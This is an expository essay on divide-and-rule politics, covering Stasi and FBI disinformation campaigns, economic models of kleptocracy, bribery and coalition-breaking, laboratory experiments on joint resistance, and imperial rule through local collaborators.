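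The Socialist Revolutionary Party's terror campaign never recovered from the discovery that Yevno Azef, the head of its Combat Organisation, was a police informer. Members had to wonder who else might be a traitor. Once police no longer need an informer, they might do more damage to a group by exposing him than they did by employing him.

### Decomposition in East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, gave its officers written instructions for spreading distrust. Directive 1/76, issued in January 1976, described how to carry out *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition", against hostile groups and individuals. Officers were to ruin reputations by mixing embarrassing facts that could be checked with plausible falsehoods that could not. They were to arrange failures in a person's career and social life until he lost confidence in himself. They were also to exploit rivalries within groups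 so that members would be too busy with one another to oppose the state.

The recommended tools included anonymous letters and telephone calls, compromising photographs, rumours, and fake leaks about the Stasi's own operations. Officers could also summon a person to a government office, with or without a believable reason. As with the chief who had been asked about oxen, his friends might not believe him when he came home and said that nothing had happened.

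Making opponents distrust one another suited East Germany's government, which wanted Western trade and recognition. It had signed the Helsinki accords in 1975, which included promises on human rights. A political trial could attract attention abroad, but foreign newspapers were unlikely to notice a reading group breaking up after a quarrel.

By the usual estimates, the Stasi had 170,000 to 190,000 informers and some 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, in a country of about 16.4 million. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk puts the number of informers closer to 110,000. Even if there were 190,000, only a little over one person in a hundred informed, so a random group of 30 people would have had about a 70% chance of containing no informers. But the Stasi concentrated its informers on the people it worried about. Two prominent leaders of the new parties that formed in late 1989, Wolfgang Schnur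 and Ibrahim Böhme, turned out to be informers.

The East German government fell anyway. The Monday protests in Leipzig were public, so informers had no secrets to give away, and distrust between neighbours mattered less when people could see 70,000 others in the street. Decomposition had helped keep the opposition small for more than a decade, but it was much less useful once people could protest without first joining a group.

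### The FBI's forged letters

An elected government can use the same methods. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff report for the United States Senate, describes the secret programmes that the FBI ran from 1956 to 1971 against communists, the Ku Klux Klan, black nationalists, the New Left and others. The FBI approved 2,370 actions, about 28 percent of which were meant to set members of a group against each other or to turn potential allies into enemies. The supervisor of the black nationalist programme argued that smaller groups would mean less violence, but the targets included the peaceful Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which Martin Luther King Jr. had led.

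One of the FBI's aims was to separate the Black Panther Party from Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), a largely white student organisation. It wrote to leaders of both the Panthers and the New Left, posing as an angry black militant who wanted nothing more to do with SDS. It also sent a Panther leader in New Jersey an insulting letter, supposedly from an SDS member. The letters could lead white radicals and Panthers to believe that the other side despised them.

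The FBI also used imaginary informers. Fourteen field offices simultaneously interviewed people contacted by members of the Revolutionary Union, a Maoist group, to make those people believe that informers had penetrated the group at a high level. Another office reported that its interviews with Panthers had led the party to suspect several members and purge them. Agents also falsely labelled members as informers, a trick known as the "snitch jacket". The head of the section that supervised some of this work told the Church Committee that, as far as he knew, nobody had been killed as a result. Asked whether this was luck or planning, he answered, "Oh, it just happened that way, I am sure."

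Some of the actions directly encouraged violence. Agents wrote anonymously to the leader of the Blackstone Rangers, a Chicago gang, telling him that the Panthers were planning to kill him. They hoped he would strike first. After two Panthers were murdered, agents circulated cartoons that showed a rival organisation called US gloating over the bodies. Field offices reported that their work had led to at least four assaults.

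It is hard to tell how much difference the programme made. Most of the evidence of success comes from field offices, which had reason to claim credit because they were reporting to the headquarters that had approved their proposals. SDS broke apart in 1969 over doctrinal disputes that could have arisen without the programme. The Panthers and US were already enemies, so the cartoons inflamed an existing feud. The campaign against the alliance between the Panthers and SDS is a clearer case of divide and rule, because the two groups had been cooperating.

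### What informers leave behind

After reunification, East Germans could read their Stasi files. The dissident Vera Wollenberger learned that her husband had been informing on her. Such discoveries might make people less trusting for years. Comparing places with many informers to places with few isn't enough to show this, because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where people were already hostile to the government or to each other.

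Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, dealt with this problem by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of Stasi district borders. District offices differed in how intensively they recruited, so these counties could have different numbers of informers despite being otherwise similar. The economists combined this comparison with an instrumental-variable method, which uses only the part of the difference in informer numbers that came from an outside source, in this case the Stasi's administrative structure.

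More Stasi informers in an East German county led to persistently lower trust after reunification, both in other people and in institutions. In an earlier working paper, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2016) also found less social activity, lower self-employment, higher unemployment and more people moving away. Some of the lost trust may have come from what people later read in their Stasi files rather than from what they feared at the time. The method can separate the effect of informers from that of a county's other characteristics, but it can't easily separate these two causes.

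The evidence from communist Poland seems to point the other way. Hager and Krakowski counted the secret police officers in each of the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia and compared them with 276 strikes and protests between 1980 and 1986, most of them part of the movement around Solidarity, the independent trade union. Within the same municipality over time, each additional officer was associated with a 0.16 standard deviation increase in protest. But shirking the "voluntary" Saturday work that the state demanded, a quieter form of resistance, was less common where there were more officers.

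Officers might have gone where protest was likely, which would produce the same pattern even if the officers had no effect. Hager and Krakowski therefore used their own instrumental variable, the Catholic priests whom the secret police had recruited or blackmailed in the regime's early years. These priests helped find further informers, and the Church, not the police, had assigned them to their towns. If chance largely determined which towns got a corruptible priest, it also partly determined which towns later had more secret police.

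In a correction to *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2024) explained that they had left the control variables out of one stage of the calculation. With these included, the estimated effect of an officer on protest falls from about 0.15 standard deviations to about 0.04 and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The reduction in shirking remains. The sample is small, so the corrected estimate doesn't rule out a real increase in protest, but the case that surveillance caused the protests now rests mainly on the comparisons over time and on what dissidents remembered.

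In those recollections, surveillance made people angry as well as afraid. The Polish secret police were often clumsy enough to be noticed, and people who found an officer photographing their meeting had someone to be angry at. Suspicion also gave them a reason to prove themselves. When Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice in 1977, its members, who included a dissident circle, suspected him of working for the police. They asked him to take part in a public hunger strike, and he won their trust by doing so. (A test like this works only if the police won't let their informers pass it, and Azef had passed a much harder one.)

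The German and Polish findings are compatible, because people may distrust their neighbours for decades and still join a strike they can see is under way. Solidarity had nearly ten million members at its height and did much of its work in the open. An informer on a strike committee could report its plans, but he couldn't make a worker doubt that the rest of the shipyard had stopped work. Informers are most dangerous to a movement while it is small and secret. Since the Second World War, dictatorships with secret police have tended to have less protest, perhaps because few oppositions reach Solidarity's size.

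### Making a deal impossible to close

Secret police usually create distrust by deceiving people. *Turning Bribes into Lemons* (Stapenhurst and Clausen, 2026) describes a way to stop two people from reaching an agreement even when both know exactly what is being done to them. Suppose a developer will make £10 million from a hotel if an auditor destroys evidence that it harms wildlife. The regulator could prevent a bribe by promising the auditor £10.1 million for the evidence, more than the developer could afford to pay her. The paper shows how the regulator can prevent it for about half that cost.

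In the simplest version, the regulator privately gives each of the two players a random number between 0 and 1. If they agree on a bribe, they share the £10 million from the hotel. If the auditor produces the evidence instead, the regulator reveals both numbers, and a player whose number is at least twice the other's wins £10.1 million. Each player wins a quarter of the time and nobody wins half the time, so the regulator pays £5.05 million on average.

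A deal is worth £10 million to the two players together, but some players would refuse to split it equally. A player with the number 1 would win half the time against a random opponent, so refusing is worth £5.05 million to him and the deal only £5 million. Anyone with a number above about 0.99 would refuse for the same reason.

Both players can work out that an opponent who is still willing to deal must have a number below 0.99. Against such an opponent, a player holding 0.99 also wins half the time, so he refuses too. The highest number at which a player will still deal then falls to about 0.98, and the same reasoning repeats until nobody accepts. Economists call this a lemons problem, after George Akerlof's account of used cars, in which the owner's eagerness to sell is a reason to suspect the car.

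This version fails if a mafia can enforce a more complicated bargain, in which the players report their numbers and make the deal only when neither would win the prize. Stapenhurst and Clausen prevent this by making the required margin of victory random as well, and they prove that no cheaper scheme blocks every such bargain. The cost falls as more people must agree to the deal. With *n* equal players it is 1/*n* of the deal's value, so with ten potential whistleblowers the regulator's cost is a tenth of that value.

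A small conspiracy is like the bribe because it needs every member to stay silent. A ruler could secretly give each suspected plotter a different chance of a reward for coming forward. Each plotter would then take a comrade's enthusiasm for the plot as a sign that the comrade had a poor chance of the reward, and that his own chance was better than he had thought. He could refuse to go on even if he admired his comrade's character.

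The comparison is weaker in other respects. In the model, the winner's prize has to be worth slightly more than the whole deal, but a king can't offer a general more than the throne. The plotters must also believe that the ruler will pay once he knows their names, which is the commitment problem again. Evidence can't be fabricated in the model, but a ruler who pays for news of conspiracies will hear about many that don't exist.

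Stapenhurst and Clausen also assume that nobody can bribe whoever deals out the numbers, and that the players can't use violence or punish a partner who refuses. But revolutionaries killed Tatarov. They point out that people who deal with each other repeatedly may give up the small gain from refusing to keep a reputation for being agreeable, and old comrades have such reputations to protect. One person's refusal also won't stop a crowd of 70,000, because an uprising doesn't need unanimous consent.

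The players could defeat the scheme if they could commit not to look at their numbers. Real opponents of a ruler can do something similar by refusing to hear private offers. In August 1980, when the Polish government sent negotiators to the striking shipyard in Gdańsk, the strikers broadcast the talks over the yard's loudspeakers.

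## Rewarding one group and punishing another

The Gdańsk strikers broadcast their talks, so the government could not split them by making a private offer to a few. But a ruler can also break up an alliance with an open offer to a whole people, as long as he can treat one group well and another badly.

In *Markets and States in Tropical Africa* (1981), the political scientist Robert Bates described how Ghana's government taxed cocoa farmers heavily while subsidising their seed and fertiliser. Officials could choose who got the subsidies, whereas a tax cut, though simpler, would have helped every farmer, including the government's enemies. The government also kept its currency overvalued, which made foreign currency scarce and let officials ration it to people who stayed loyal.

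### A bribe the ruler never pays

The economists Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, turned this observation into a model. They wanted to explain how rulers such as Mobutu in Zaire and Trujillo in the Dominican Republic could rob almost everyone for some thirty years without much of a following. Their model has a ruler and two groups of producers, who could be the hill people and the coast people again. It takes both peoples to remove the ruler. Each period runs as follows:

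1. The ruler announces a tax rate, and any payment, for each people.
2. Either people may propose to remove him. If neither does, he collects the taxes he announced.
3. If the hill people propose it, the ruler makes a new offer before the coast people answer. He can tax the hills as heavily as he likes and give the coast the proceeds, along with everything else he has.
4. The coast people choose. If they join the hill people, the ruler falls and the two peoples govern themselves for good, without taxes. If they refuse, they get the new offer for one period, and then the ruler goes back to his old taxes.

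Here the coast people are the pivotal group, because their consent decides whether the challenge succeeds. They must choose between one very good period followed by the usual robbery, and lasting freedom. If the ruler can make that one period good enough, they refuse to consent to the challenge.

The hill people can work this out in advance, so they propose nothing. The coast people also propose nothing, because the ruler would respond by bribing the hill people. He therefore taxes both peoples without ever paying the bribe. A visitor would see neither a revolt nor a favoured group, and might conclude that the subjects were content or intimidated.

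### How much money he needs

Acemoglu and colleagues give a condition for when the ruler can afford the bribe. For example, suppose people cut their work in proportion to the tax, so that a 50 percent tax halves their output. An untaxed people produces 1 and has a benefit of 0.5 after subtracting the effort of producing it. At a tax rate *t*, their benefit is (1 − *t*)²/2, and the ruler collects *t*(1 − *t*). He collects the most at 50 percent, which brings him 0.25 from each people and leaves each with a benefit of 0.125.

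Suppose also that people value a gain in the next period half as much as the same gain now (a discount factor of 0.5). Freedom is then worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 1.

If the ruler takes the maximum from both peoples and the hill people propose to remove him, he can offer the coast people a period without taxes, worth 0.5, plus the 0.25 he collects in the hills. After that they return to 0.125 a period, which is worth 0.125 in total today. The offer comes to

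0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875

and since freedom is worth 1, the coast people join the revolt. Full extraction fails.

Now suppose that a foreign government sends the ruler aid, which will stop if he falls. He can add a period's aid to the bribe, so he needs 0.125 to bring the offer up to 1. That is an eighth of what one people produces when untaxed. (A shortened formula printed later in the paper drops a term and would wrongly put the figure at zero.)

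A ruler without aid can stay in power by lowering his everyday taxes until the people on the coast have less to gain from removing him.

| Aid per period | Highest safe tax rate | Benefit left to each people | Ruler's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 0.25 | 0.414 |
| 0.05 | 37% | 0.20 | 0.515 |
| 0.125 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.625 |

Aid of 0.125 raises the ruler's income by 0.211, because he keeps the aid and can also collect more tax. The aid halves what each group has left, even though he spends none of it on bribes or soldiers.

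Threats matter more to the ruler without aid, who normally taxes at 29 percent and can threaten to raise a challenger's rate to 50. A ruler who already takes 50 percent from everyone cannot raise more money by taxing a challenger harder, so he relies entirely on being able to buy off the other side.

### Patience, oil and inequality

Aid helps the ruler in this model because his subjects would lose it by removing him. If the donor promised to keep paying whoever governed, the two peoples would share the money after his fall and have more reason to revolt. Revenue from oil or copper would also continue after his fall. The ruler can offer the coast people all of one period's revenue, while removing him would give them half of it in every period. At a discount factor of 0.5 these are worth the same, so the revenue makes no difference. It helps the ruler if his subjects are less patient than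 that and hurts him if they are more patient.

Patience also affects how much the ruler can take without oil. If the discount factor is 0.4 or lower, the ruler in the example can take the maximum without aid. If it is 0.9, he would need aid of 3.125 a period to do so, more than three times what the people would produce untaxed, and without aid he could tax at only about 3 percent.

Acemoglu and colleagues think a discount factor below 0.5 may be reasonable, because a period in the model need not be a year. If people discount the future by 10 percent a year, a factor of 0.5 corresponds to a period of between six and seven years. But the ruler's offer then has to last that long too, and the model assumes he can commit to it for the whole period. If his subjects doubted that he would go on paying, he would have to lower his everyday taxes to stay safe.

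The paper contradicts itself about inequality. Its abstract lists inequality between the two groups as one of the things that help a kleptocrat, but its introduction and derivation lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose the coast people's productivity rises to 1.2 and the hill people's falls to 0.8. To take the maximum from everyone, the ruler now needs 0.38 in aid instead of 0.125, because the coast people lose more to his taxes and the hills yield less money to bribe them with. He could buy off the hill people without any aid, but that doesn't help him if they make the proposal and the coast people have the deciding vote.

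Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that this is why the cattle owners of Botswana and the sugar planters of Mauritius could restrain their governments. But the result depends on the order in which the ruler and the two peoples act. If the ruler could wait until both peoples had agreed to remove him and then approach either one, he would choose the poorer hill people, and inequality would help him. Acemoglu and colleagues find their own order of moves more plausible, but a ruler with good informers might well be able to choose which people to approach.

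The model also treats each group as a single person, so no member can leave the risk to others. It includes no uncertainty, and as long as aid isn't negative, the ruler can always find a tax low enough to keep him in power. Real kleptocrats sometimes fall, and most pay many bribes. Acemoglu and colleagues conjecture that adding uncertainty would produce occasional challenges and punishments.

The theory is hard to test because it predicts that rival groups won't combine against the ruler, which leaves no event to observe. Oil countries are more often dictatorships, which fits the theory, but oil can also keep a dictator in power by paying for soldiers, or by letting the government do without taxes and so without its subjects' consent.

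### Agreeing on where the line is

The political scientist Barry Weingast studied a similar triangle in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In his game the two groups decide at the same moment whether to resist, and they may face the same ruler again and again. Cason and Mui used the following payoffs in their version:

| What happens | Ruler | Victim | Beneficiary |
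|---|---|---|---|
| He leaves both alone | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| He robs one, and neither resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| He robs one, and only the victim resists | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| He robs one, and only the beneficiary resists | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| He robs one, and both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The ruler takes 6 from the victim. Half of that is wasted, and he keeps 2 and gives 1 to the beneficiary. The victim will resist if it thinks the chance that the beneficiary will help is greater than one in six. But the beneficiary does better by not resisting, whatever the victim does. If the ruler robbed both groups, each would have 2 left and good reason to resist with the other, so it is safer for him to rob one group and give the other a small share.

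The groups can protect themselves if they expect to keep facing the ruler. Suppose they agree to stop helping each other for good if either ever fails to help, after which the ruler would rob them both. A beneficiary that stays out gains 2 in the current round (9 instead of 7) but gets 2 instead of 8 in every later round. With a discount factor above 0.25, it does better to help, so a ruler who understands the agreement leaves both groups alone.

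But the groups need to agree on what counts as robbery. If a king seizes land in the hills to build a road, the coast people may regard this as ordinary government and do nothing. The hill people can't tell whether the coast people have broken the pact or don't think it applies. Weingast thought that honest disagreement about what a ruler may do was a main reason people so rarely act together against him.

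A constitution, or a pact between party leaders, can settle in advance which limits on the ruler the groups will defend together. In Weingast's account, this can work without a court strong enough to punish the ruler, because if a limit is common knowledge, each group will expect the others to resist when the ruler breaches it.

England in the 1680s is one of his examples. The Tories had stood by, and often helped, while the crown removed its Whig opponents from town governments. When James II turned on the Tories too, leaders of both parties combined to replace him. The settlement of 1689 then listed things no king could do, such as raising taxes or keeping a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent.

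An agreed limit on the ruler makes joint resistance possible but doesn't guarantee it. The repeated game has another stable outcome, in which the ruler robs the same group forever and neither group resists because neither expects the other to. A written constitution gives people a reason to expect joint resistance, but only if they think others take it seriously. Zaire had several constitutions under Mobutu, but they did little to restrain him. A ruler can also offer one group a reward for agreeing to change the limit.

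### Why supporters put up with theft

In Weingast's model, the group the ruler favors gets a share of what he takes from the other group. The economist Gerard Padró i Miquel showed in *The Control of Politicians in Divided Societies* (2007) that a ruler can rob the favored group too. In his model, the ruler belongs to one of two groups and needs its support. His group could remove him by withdrawing that support, but it tolerates the theft because power might then pass to the other group, whose leader would treat it worse.

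An invented example shows how much this fear could be worth to him. Suppose the ruler comes from the coast. The coast people would have 10 a year if nobody robbed them, and 2 a year under a ruler from the hills. If they overthrow their ruler, they enjoy one year without theft. The next ruler then comes from the coast with probability 0.7 or from the hills with probability 0.3. A new coast ruler would steal as much as the old one. The discount factor is 0.9 a year.

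Write *u* for what the ruler leaves the coast people each year. As a yearly average that gives more weight to earlier years, overthrowing him is worth

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (0.7*u* + 0.3 × 2)

and they keep him if *u* is at least this much, which means at least about 4.2. He can therefore steal nearly 6 out of every 10 from his own supporters. If the chance of a hill takeover is only 0.1, he can still steal 3.8. If there is no such chance, he can't steal anything, because they would overthrow him every year and enjoy the year without theft.

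A ruler can also steal more from his own group when they expect worse treatment from the other side. If the coast people expected to have 5 a year under a hill ruler instead of 2, their own ruler could steal only about 3.6. He therefore has good reason to make the hill people look dangerous. He doesn't need to hide his theft, because a coast farmer can know exactly how much he has stolen and still fight for him. Harsh rulers on the two sides also help each other. When a hill ruler robs the coast, coast people become more afraid of the next hill ruler and more willing to put up with theft by a coast ruler.

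Debs's doctoral thesis in economics, *On Dictatorships* (2007), develops a more general model of this kind. The ruler typically relies on the group that is most afraid of the alternative to his rule, and he invests in anything that deepens the division. Debs uses the model to explain why corruption tends to be worse where the media are less free, even in countries where everyone knows about the corruption. A ruler may want to control the newspapers so that he can frighten his supporters, whether or not he can hide his corruption.

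If a hill leader would really treat the coast people that badly whatever the present ruler had done, that ruler is benefiting from an old division rather than practising divide and rule.

### Paying groups in order

With more than two groups, a ruler can save money by choosing whom to pay first. Suppose he rules three peoples. A people that revolts alone loses 4, one that revolts with one partner gains 2, and one that revolts with two partners gains 6. If each expects the other two to revolt, all three will. The ruler could prevent this by paying each slightly more than 6 to stay loyal, but that would cost him more than 18.

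He can do it much more cheaply by making different offers:

| People | Most partners it can expect | Gain from revolt | Offer for loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 6 | slightly more than 6 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | slightly more than 2 |
| Third | 0 | −4 | pays slightly less than 4 |

The first people does better by staying loyal whatever the others do. The second knows this and expects at most one partner in a revolt, so a payment of slightly more than 2 is enough to keep it loyal. The third knows it would be fighting alone, so it needs no payment, and the ruler can charge it almost 4 before a hopeless revolt becomes the better choice. The scheme costs him about 4 overall, because the third people's payment covers nearly half of the bribes.

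The peoples can all decide on the same day instead of one after another, as long as each can follow the reasoning of those earlier in the order. But the offers must be public, because the second people accepts 2 only because it knows that the first has been promised 6. If the ruler kept that promise secret, he might have to pay the second people 6 too. Secrecy would help him if he wanted the peoples to suspect one another, but here he needs each to be sure that its neighbours have accepted his offers.

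Eyal Winter described the principle in *Incentives and Discrimination* (2004), a study of workers whose efforts reinforce one another. An employer who wants to be certain that everyone will work may do best to pay identical workers different wages. The three peoples in the example are also identical, so the ruler could draw lots to decide which of them gets 6 and which has to pay. His subjects might put the unequal treatment down to favouritism or an old friendship between the palace and the first people, even though it follows from the ruler's calculation alone.

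When the groups differ, the order matters. Chan shows that, in a broad class of cases, the ruler should start with the groups that have the least at stake in what the others do. Suppose that one of the three peoples has twice as much to gain or lose as each of the others. The ruler pays about 12 + 2 − 4 = 10 if he puts that people first, and about 6 + 2 − 8 = 0 if he puts it last. In Chan's analysis of networks, the members' connections make no difference to the order, although economists have often supposed that the best-connected members should get the best offers.

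A more optimistic ruler could pay nobody and hope that each people stays home for fear of revolting alone. Chan shows that the ranked scheme is the best choice for a wide range of pessimistic rulers, including some who don't expect the worst. But his proof assumes that everybody knows what everybody else stands to gain. If the first people would really gain 8 from a joint revolt, the offer of slightly more than 6 doesn't guarantee its loyalty. The second people then has reason to ask for more, and the third may not be alone if it revolts.

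Rome used unequal terms of this kind in 338 BC, after it defeated a league of neighbouring Latin cities. According to Livy, Rome gave the people of Lanuvium full citizenship, but it took land from Tibur and Praeneste. It tore down the walls of Velitrae and moved the town's senators across the Tiber. Most of the remaining Latin cities lost the right to trade, marry or hold councils with one another. Capua, further south, received citizenship without the vote. When Hannibal invaded Italy a little over a century later, Capua went over to him, but the Latin cities stayed with Rome. The unequal terms may have helped keep them loyal, though by then they had also shared in several generations of Roman victories.

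### Students with something to steal

Cason and Mui tested Weingast's game with students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. They ran 42 sessions with 378 people and compared the results with those of 144 people from their earlier study. In each group of three, one student was the leader and the other two were responders, with the payoffs listed above. The instructions didn't mention rulers or theft. The leader chose a square labelled A, B, C or D, and the responders chose X or Y.

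Some students got new partners after every round. Others kept the same partners for 50 rounds, eight rounds, or a number determined by an eight-sided die. In some sessions, before deciding, each of the two responders could send the other a private message saying whether they intended to resist.

A few leaders tried robbing both responders at once. In the first ten rounds, the responders defeated 69 percent of these attempts by resisting together. After that, in more than 95 percent of robberies, the leader robbed one responder and gave the other a share. Leaders in the later rounds robbed someone more than 92 percent of the time when players changed partners every round and couldn't send messages.

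A beneficiary who helped the victim risked becoming the next victim. In nine of the games that lasted eight rounds, the leader robbed one responder in the first round and only the beneficiary resisted. The leader then made that beneficiary the new victim in eight of them. In 13 other games both responders resisted in the first round, and the leader then targeted the beneficiary in ten of them. Weingast had expected repetition to help the groups, but it also gave the leader time to retaliate.

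Cason and Mui therefore ran more sessions, with the computer shuffling the responders' labels every round. The same three people stayed together, but the leader could no longer tell which of the two responders had resisted as a beneficiary. In the later rounds, joint resistance defeated 24.8 percent of robberies, compared with 8.4 percent when the labels were fixed. Beneficiaries resisted 30.2 percent of the time, up from 12.8 percent.

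The secret ballot gave voters similar protection. Until 1872, British voters declared their choice in public, and a landlord could evict a tenant who had voted against the landlord's candidate. Afterwards the landlord could still see that his candidate had lost, but he didn't know how each tenant had voted.

Private messages also helped, but who sent them mattered a great deal. The table combines the four kinds of session in which responders could send messages.

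| Who said they would resist | Robberies | Successful joint resistance | Range across kinds of session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 25 | 1–4% |
| Only the beneficiary | 173 | 33 | 12–33% |
| Both | 571 | 337 | 48–70% |

Victims promised to resist in about 73 percent of the robberies, but these promises revealed little because every victim wants help. Beneficiaries promised to resist in only 32 percent, and victims could learn something from those promises because a beneficiary who cared only about money had no reason to resist.

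Yet some beneficiaries did resist, even when they might never meet their partner again. Cason and Mui explain this by saying that some people dislike the robbery enough to pay to stop it. For two such people the game becomes a stag hunt once more, and each needs to find out whether the other feels the same way. Sending a message is an easy way to do this, and the leader can't punish anyone for a message he hasn't seen.

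Letting players send messages reduced robbery about as much as keeping them together did. When players kept changing partners and could not send messages, the robbery rate was 92.5 percent. Messages alone reduced it to 75.3 percent. Staying together alone reduced it to between 67 and 88 percent, depending on how long players stayed together. With both, it fell to between 44 and 60 percent. Individual sessions varied a great deal. When students stayed together for 50 rounds and could send messages, leaders robbed someone in 10 percent of the later rounds in one session and in 94 percent in another.

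The students typically took home between 25 and 40 US dollars at Purdue, or between 30 and 60 Australian dollars at Monash. A player who resisted alone lost one point in that round. A real beneficiary might refuse to side with the victim because he could lose his farm or his life. But he might also be more willing to resist, if he hated the ruler far more than any student hated the person who had chosen square B. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger outside the laboratory. Each group was also played by a single student, who had no followers to persuade and no history of feuding with the other side.

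For these reasons, 24.8 percent isn't an estimate of how often a real population would resist. The comparison with 8.4 percent is more useful, because shuffling the labels changed none of the payoffs in the table and removed only the leader's ability to single somebody out. The comparison rests on six nine-person sessions with fixed labels and six with shuffled labels, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But fear of becoming the next victim evidently kept some beneficiaries from helping, even when they stood to lose only a few dollars.

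## Governing through collaborators

In Cason and Mui's experiments, a single student represented each group, so a leader could not win over only part of a group. Real groups have chiefs, judges, priests and tax collectors whom the others follow, and a ruler can make his offer to them alone. Those who accept become collaborators, meaning members of the ruled population who govern, tax, fight or inform for him.

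Étienne de la Boétie wrote *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* in about 1552, while he was a law student. In it he asked why so many cities and nations obey one man who has only the power they give him. He did not think soldiers were the reason. He believed that palace guards turn away the badly dressed and unarmed but not the well-armed men who could carry out a plot, and that Roman emperors were killed by their own archers more often than the archers saved them.

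His answer was that a tyrant rules through a chain of people who profit from the tyranny. Five or six favourites share the tyrant's pleasures and plunder. Six hundred people profit under them, and those six hundred put six thousand more in charge of provinces and money. The six thousand do so much harm that they could not keep their posts or escape the law without protection from above. Below them, hundreds of thousands more have something to gain. The first three ranks total about 6,600 people. France had perhaps 17 million inhabitants at the time, so about one person in 2,500 would have been governing the rest.

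The favourites also shield the tyrant from blame. La Boétie noticed that peasants cursed them rather than him for famines, plagues and every other misfortune, so a tyrant can calm a province by dismissing a minister. But the favourites are not safe themselves, because no law binds the man who made them rich. He can take back their wealth along with their lives, as Nero did with his old tutor Seneca. La Boétie thought this was why so many tyrants had been killed by their closest favourites.

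### Buying the headmen

A ruler seldom has to create the local leaders whose support he buys. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) points out that people everywhere live within some social structure, so a new state imposes its authority on communities that often already have leaders.

Suppose the hill people are 10,000 households in 100 villages, each with a headman. In the example of the hills and the coast, a payment of more than 6 kept a people loyal even if others were certain to revolt. Paying 7 to every household would cost the ruler 70,000, while paying 7 to each headman would cost 700.

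The other households have received nothing and are as angry as before, but a revolt has become much harder to start. The headman is the one who could have called the men out and shamed those who stayed behind, which is how small communities overcome Olson's collective action problem. He also holds the village's tax money, which could have bought weapons. And he hears who is complaining, which he now reports to the palace instead of to the headman in the next valley.

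The villagers can look for another leader, perhaps a younger brother whom the headman has cheated of land. A hated headman therefore needs the ruler's soldiers, which makes him more loyal. But he is also less useful to the ruler, because the villagers stop telling him things and obey him only while the soldiers are near.

The political scientist Ilia Xypolia argues that British divide and rule worked vertically as well as horizontally. Buying headmen is a simple example of vertical division, since it separates a people from its own leaders without setting it against another people.

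### Robinson's two bargains

The historian Ronald Robinson based a theory of European empire on people like these headmen. In *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism* (1972), he argued that collaboration explained both how a handful of European governors had managed the societies of Africa and Asia and how fairly small nationalist elites had later persuaded them to leave.

In Robinson's account, a collaborator has to keep two bargains. He supplies the empire with order, taxes, labour and local knowledge in return for troops, office, trade or a share of the revenue, and he gives his own people protection and favours in return for obedience. If he fails his own people, they stop obeying him, and he soon can't supply what the empire wants.

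Suppose a chief's people will tolerate 100 a year in taxes, and he needs 30 for his household and for gifts to his followers. The empire can take up to 70. Then the harvest fails and the people will tolerate only 60. If the empire accepts 30, the chief can stay loyal. If it insists on 70, he must either overtax his people until they drive him out or join them against the empire. Changes in prices, rivals and religious movements can also upset these terms, so the chief's bargains with the empire and with his people need constant renewal.

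Ruling through collaborators also makes enemies. Each chief an empire supports has a rival it passed over, and its schools train clerks and lawyers who want the posts it reserves for Europeans. Robinson thought nationalist leaders succeeded when they united enough of these people with former collaborators and got them to stop cooperating. The empire could then leave or govern by force, which usually required more than it was willing to commit.

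*Informal Empire* notes that Robinson's concept also covers informal empire, in which a power gets trade and influence without annexing territory. A local government that enforces foreign merchants' contracts is collaborating even though there is no foreign governor.

The theory is hard to refute, because any empire that lasted must have had enough collaborators and any that ended can be said to have run out of them. Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, in *Cooperation and Empire*, concede that it may have been something of a truism, but say that most earlier historians had ignored it. They also object to the word "collaboration", which reminds French and German readers of the Nazi occupation. They use "cooperation" for most cases and reserve "collaboration" for people who chose to serve an empire knowing that it would overturn the existing order. One possible case is Ghulam Husain Khan, from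 a family of Mughal officials, who entered British service in the 1770s and described how the East India Company was draining Bengal of its wealth.

The word "cooperation" can also mislead, because colonial officials often used force to get the declarations of consent they sent home. *Patrons, Clients, and Empire*, a study of Asian, African and Pacific colonies, reports that European over-rule offered advantages to a local ruler and his dynasty, but that he could lose his throne if he refused it.

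### A thousand officials in India

The 1901 census counted about 294 million people in India, some 232 million of them in provinces under direct British rule. The Indian Civil Service, which held the senior posts in those provinces, had about a thousand members, or one for every 232,000 people, and nearly all of them were British. Indians did most of the remaining government work, as deputy magistrates, clerks, constables and village accountants. The army had roughly 75,000 British soldiers and twice as many Indian ones.

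The East India Company fixed the land tax in Bengal permanently in 1793. Landlords called zamindars collected rent from the peasants, handed over the fixed sum and kept the rest, so they gained whenever rents rose. In 1829 the governor-general, William Bentinck, called this settlement a failure in many respects. He still valued it as a protection against revolution, because it had created rich landowners who were "deeply interested in the continuance of the British Dominion" and had command over the mass of the people.

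The other 62 million Indians, a little over a fifth of the population, lived in some 600 princely states, which covered about two-fifths of the land. The princes kept their thrones, revenues and much of their authority at home, but gave up their foreign policy, including direct dealings with one another. As in Motyl's wheel without a rim, each had his own bargain with the centre.

Some of these bargains had begun on very different terms. When British diplomats first came to Hyderabad, the largest of the states, its court saw them as possible clients or at best auxiliaries. According to Bührer and colleagues, the diplomats had to follow Indo-Persian court etiquette, and the ruler, the Nizam, would cooperate only if the British supplied troops he could use against his Indian enemies. His successors came to depend on those troops, and the British could then ask for more in return.

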